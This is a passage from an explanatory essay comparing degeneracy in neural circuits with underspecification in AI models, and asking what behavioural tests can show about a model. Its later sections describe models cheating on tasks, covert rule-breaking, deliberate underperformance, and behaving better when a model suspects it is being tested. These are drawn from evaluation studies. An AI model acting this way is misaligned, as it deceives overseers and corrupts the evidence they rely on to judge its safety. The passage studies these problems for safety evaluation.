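Researchers also very rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same individual. Mapping the wiring destroys the brain, so they have to make every recording and perturbation first. If the connectome later shows that one more recording would have settled the mechanism, they can no longer make that recording. They could use another animal's connectome to plan the recordings, which should work best in species whose wiring varies little between individuals.

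Haspel and colleagues propose to avoid part of this problem by pooling data from many worms. They want to stimulate each neuron, and combinations of neurons, while recording all the others. The worm's 302 neurons make 45,451 pairs, far too many to test in one animal. Pooling is reasonable if corresponding neurons work in nearly the same way in every worm, which Haspel and colleagues argue is largely true. But if worms compensate for differences as crabs do, a model that combines one worm's neurons with another's could fail. Haspel and colleagues list whether degeneracy matters as an open question.

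### Reporting what remains

If several mechanisms still fit after all the available measurements, reporting only the best one hides the others. A modeller can instead report the solution set $S$ and, for any prediction $p$, the range of values that its members give:

$$\Big[\min_{\theta\in S} p(\theta),\ \max_{\theta\in S} p(\theta)\Big]$$

For the cell with three constant conductances, every solution rests at −50 mV, but the predicted voltage after a drug blocks the third channel ranges from −80 to −50 mV. A single solution would not reveal this range. Because the predictions differ so widely, blocking the third channel and measuring the voltage would help distinguish the solutions.

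Reporting model predictions as ranges or groups is safer than averaging them. In some of the fly models, T4c cells prefer upward motion, and in others they prefer downward motion. Averaging the two groups' responses could produce a cell with no preference, which neither group predicts. Lappalainen and colleagues therefore report the groups separately and use agreement among the models as a measure of confidence, including for the 33 cell types whose brightness preference no experiment had established.

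The models can agree and still be wrong if they share a mistake. All 50 leave out neuromodulators and electrical synapses, so they could agree on a wrong prediction for a response that depends on either. The best-performing group also mispredicted how one well-studied cell type, Tm4, responds to a brief flash.

The models may also miss part of the solution set. If one solution in twenty disagreed with the rest and training were equally likely to produce any solution, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that none of the 50 models was a disagreeing one ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$). Training produces some solutions more often than others, so the true chance could be much higher.

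## The same inference in behavioural tests of AI systems

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models of the same fly circuit and could see where the models differed. The developer of a large AI model usually has one finished model and judges it mainly by its behaviour. In a behavioural evaluation, testers give the model questions, conversations or tasks, record its answers and actions, and score them. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether the model can repair a faulty program. Others measure conduct, such as whether it admits its mistakes or refuses to help with a crime. If the model behaves well on these tests, people may infer that it will also behave well in use.

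The argument against validating an emulation by behaviour alone also applies, at least in part, to behavioural tests of AI systems. Testers can try only a finite number of situations, and models that behave the same way in all of them may behave differently in others.

### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described an early version of the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data but behave differently under other conditions.

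One of their illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people $I$ follows

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is how long the infection lasts. Early case counts reveal only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. For example, an infection with $\beta = 0.5$ per day that lasts 4 days and one with $\beta = 0.35$ that lasts 10 days both grow by 0.25 per day. In the full model, the first eventually infects about 80 per cent of the population and the second about 97 per cent. A modeller who tested the two settings only on more data from the first weeks would find them equally good.

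D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on degraded images, such as pixelated ones. The team proposed that developers add stress tests, which are also behavioural, for the conditions in which a model will be used. These tests help when developers can identify those conditions in advance.

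### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws the picture. Because the picture shows the network's output for every input in its domain, no further test of inputs and outputs within that domain, including a stress test, could distinguish the two networks.

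The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would be the parents of the next generation. It produces a picture of a skull, although nobody had set out to make one. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layers, started it from random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error, until it reproduced the skull.

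The activity of each internal unit can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the skull becomes symmetric only at the final output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns.

Changing single weights made the difference between the networks visible in the pictures they produced. In the bred network, changing one weight altered the height of the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and nearly always broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues got similar results when they changed many weights at once in random directions, so the contrast does not depend on which individual weights they looked at.

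It is less clear how much this matters for an AI model that nobody alters. The two skull networks will never behave differently while their weights stay the same. But developers often keep training a model after testing it, and two models that passed the same tests could then change in different ways. Kumar and colleagues also argue that a disorganised network will generalise worse to unfamiliar inputs. The skull example cannot be used to test this claim, because the network was trained on every pixel.

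Their evidence from language models comes from GPT-3, released in 2020. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as ten animals instead of nine in all three. They conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures for the two sums. But a single procedure would explain the errors equally well if the names of the objects could disturb it. They also acknowledge that such errors are harder to find in larger models. Larger models may still be disorganised despite giving better answers, or they may be less disorganised.

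### Do trained networks end up alike?

Researchers can train many small networks on the same task and measure how much they differ. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings developed qualitatively different solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same for networks trained to switch between rhythms, and compares the result to degeneracy in biological circuits.

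Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined what makes such differences larger or smaller. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, whose units feed back to one another, on four tasks. One task was to generate a steady wave, much as a central pattern generator does. They stopped training each network at a similar error, then compared the networks in three ways.

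For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial, or of a delay within it, and measured how much the networks' errors varied. For dynamics, they compared how the networks' activity evolved over time. For weights, they used

$$d(W_1, W_2) = \min_P \|W_1 - P^{\top} W_2 P\|$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of connection strengths and $P$ reorders the units. The reordering prevents a mere difference in labels from counting. If unit 1 drives unit 2 in one network and unit 2 drives unit 1 in another, swapping the labels makes the networks identical and the distance zero.

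The table shows how each change affected the differences among networks.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | smaller | larger | smaller |
| More change in internal features during training | smaller | larger | larger |
| Larger network | smaller | smaller | smaller |
| Penalty favouring simpler connections | smaller | smaller | smaller |

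The first row partly supports the objection that rich behaviour leaves room for only one mechanism. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their weights more different, so whether the tasks narrowed the possible mechanisms depends on whether one describes those mechanisms by activity or by weights. The second row shows a limit of internal comparisons. Networks whose activity was more alike on the training task varied more in their errors on longer trials. Huang and colleagues think these networks may have fitted the training conditions too closely.

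The effect of size matters most for large AI models, where other researchers have found a similar trend. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared way of representing the world. They compared which items in a set of captioned pictures each model represented as most similar. More capable models agreed more, even when one had learned from images and the other from text. Particular mechanisms recur too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found consistent circuits for one grammatical task in language models of several sizes, and similar components for continuing a sequence in several families of models.

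If training reliably leads to the same mechanism, what testers learn about one model should apply to the next, and the number of other mechanisms that could have passed the test matters less. But the agreement is still far from complete. In Huh and colleagues' study, the best match between a language model and a vision model scored about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means each item has all the same neighbours in both models. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. Two models can also represent the same pictures as similar and still act differently on those representations.

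Networks may also converge on similar solutions more because of how researchers train them than because of what the task requires. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that resembles its predecessors'. The later networks solved the same tasks in ways that standard training had not produced. They kept information in changing patterns of activity, whereas the usual networks held it in stable ones, and some did better under difficult new conditions. Similarity among networks therefore doesn't rule out other mechanisms that would work, and the networks may share a flaw that a different training method would have avoided.

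### One network, many explanations

Anyone with access to an AI model can read its weights, so developers might hope to study its mechanism directly instead of running behavioural tests. Mechanistic interpretability attempts this by looking for understandable procedures inside the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) asks whether its methods lead to a single explanation.

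They trained a tiny network, with two internal layers of three units each, to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, which had 45,543 consistent interpretations as sets of logic gates, an average of about 536 each. They then started from two candidate procedures and looked for units that corresponded to each step. A set of units counted as a match only if changing the units for a step affected the output exactly as changing that step would. They found 159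 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

For example, suppose a single unit's activity is 0 when both its inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If we count activity above 0.5 as "on", the unit computes OR. If we count only activity above 1.5 as "on", it computes AND. The activity alone doesn't determine which description to use, even though we know it exactly in every case.

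When the networks' internal layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in this comparison had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, which again suggests that richer behaviour leaves fewer possible explanations.

These networks are tiny and have only four possible inputs, so few tests could show an explanation to be wrong. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token (a word or part of a word) from earlier in a sequence. For example, if "A B C D" is followed by some other tokens and then "A B C" again, the model should produce D. The team used common tokens in some tests and rare ones in others. They extracted 75 circuits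 with an automated method, which replaces a connection's signal with the signal from a scrambled prompt and discards the connection if the model's output hardly changes.

The team found no reliable evidence that the models process common and rare tokens by different mechanisms. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency groups shared only 37 per cent of their combined connections, but two circuits from the same group, extracted with fresh examples, shared only 38 per cent. The connections found for one group also improved accuracy on the other groups by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

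A method that never detected a difference would have given the same result, so they tested theirs on a case with a known answer. They trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Before extracting circuits, they confirmed in six networks that disabling one set of components impaired copying and disabling another set impaired recall. The method then found circuits that overlapped much less, and connections specific to one task did not help with the other.

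Both studies show that one network can have many descriptions. This differs from degeneracy in crabs, where the animals themselves differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results are consistent with a model having several independent pathways for one task but do not establish that it does. They tested one family of fairly small models on two tasks, the other being subject–verb agreement, so the results may not carry over to the largest models.

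Méloux and colleagues discuss whether a model's behaviour needs a single explanation. Several explanations may work equally well for someone who only wants to predict or control the model. But in safety testing, two explanations that agree on familiar inputs could predict different behaviour on unfamiliar ones, and a tester would want to know which to trust.

### Passing a test in the wrong way

Large models can also reach equal scores by different processes when one of them has found a way around the task. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. The result can depend on whether the evaluators count an attempt as a success when the model cheated.

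Suppose a model passes 60 per cent of tasks that take a person 100 hours, but cheats in a third of those passes. Its horizon is above 100 hours if cheating counts as success, but below 100 hours if cheating counts as failure, because the model then passes only 40 per cent.

An automatic scorer that checks only the final result would give an honest pass and a cheated one the same score. A record of what the model did during the task can distinguish them, without access to the model's weights. This is like recording a crab's neurons as well as the movement of its stomach.

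A model that recognises a test is harder to assess. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against such behaviour, its rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

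The models' written reasoning often included statements that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the trained model recognising tests more often.

A model that can recognise tests can appear to become safer even when its behaviour in real use has not changed. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested, and misbehaves 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 2 per cent of them. If further training raises recognition to 98 per cent, they will see a rate of 0.2 per cent and may think the model is ten times safer. But if it suspects a test in only 5 per cent of real situations, both before and after the training,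 it will misbehave in 9.5 per cent of them throughout.

More tests of the same kind would make the 0.2 per cent more precise but no better as a guide to the 9.5 per cent. Testers could make the tests more realistic, observe the model in use, or read its reasoning, though a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

### How an AI model differs from a brain

Researchers can read every weight of an AI model, run thousands of identical copies and disable any part of one copy without harming the others. They can't do this with a crab's ganglion, which deteriorates in the dish, or with a brain that they have to destroy to map its wiring. They can also change one word of a prompt and run the model again from the same state. If the random choices are also the same, any difference in the answer must come from that word.

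Access to an AI model's weights considerably weakens the parallel with neural circuits. Much of the uncertainty about real neurons comes from conductances that nobody measured and cells that nobody recorded, whereas every parameter of an AI model can be known. Interpretability research shows that some uncertainty remains even so, because complete knowledge of the weights does not by itself give a unique explanation of what they do. Outside testers often have access only to a model's answers, so they can't measure its parameters, just as someone who records only a crab's rhythm can't measure the conductances that produce it.

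An AI model also usually has no original to match. Two models with different mechanisms may both be acceptable if both behave well, just as two crabs can both digest their food. The half of the emulation argument that requires the right internal dynamics therefore mostly does not apply. The concern about untested situations still does, and it is worse in one respect. Someone testing an emulation of a living animal could put both in a new situation and compare them, but there may be no agreed standard for what a new AI model should do. The main exception is a model trained to imitate another, or compressed from it, because developers can run both on the same inputs. Kumar and colleagues' second skull was such a copy, and it shows that a model can match another's output perfectly and still work differently inside.

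Behavioural evidence is weaker for an AI model than for a crab because the model may respond to being tested. A crab's pyloric circuit cannot distinguish an experiment on its temperature tolerance from a warm day. An emulated person would probably know about the tests, so in this respect, evaluating an AI is more like validating a human emulation than studying the stomatogastric ganglion. Exact access to the model might also help here, because if researchers could find the internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use, they could suppress it in a copy and see whether the copy behaved worse. They would have to check that they had suppressed the right activity and nothing else that affects the model's conduct.

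Developers also train models to behave well in situations much like those in the tests. This makes passing a test weaker evidence about the mechanism, just as a behavioural match is weaker evidence when an emulation has been tuned to produce it.

### What behavioural tests can establish

A failed behavioural test is still informative, because a model that deceives a tester once is capable of deception, whatever mechanism is responsible. Testers can also use behavioural tests to compare two versions of a model on the same tasks, and stress tests can reveal differences that don't show up in ordinary scores.

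Behavioural tests can put an upper limit on how often a model fails in familiar situations. Testers can run copies of the model in parallel, so they can collect samples that would be impossibly large with animals. If a model handles 300,000 randomly chosen conversations without a serious failure, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. The calculation is the same as for an emulation that passes in 3,000 situations.

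The result holds only if the test conversations resemble those the model will have in use, the scorer recognises failures, and the model does not behave differently because it is being tested. Even then, if the model held 10 million conversations a day, the result would be compatible with nearly 100 serious failures daily. Developers would need to keep monitoring the model after its release to find them.
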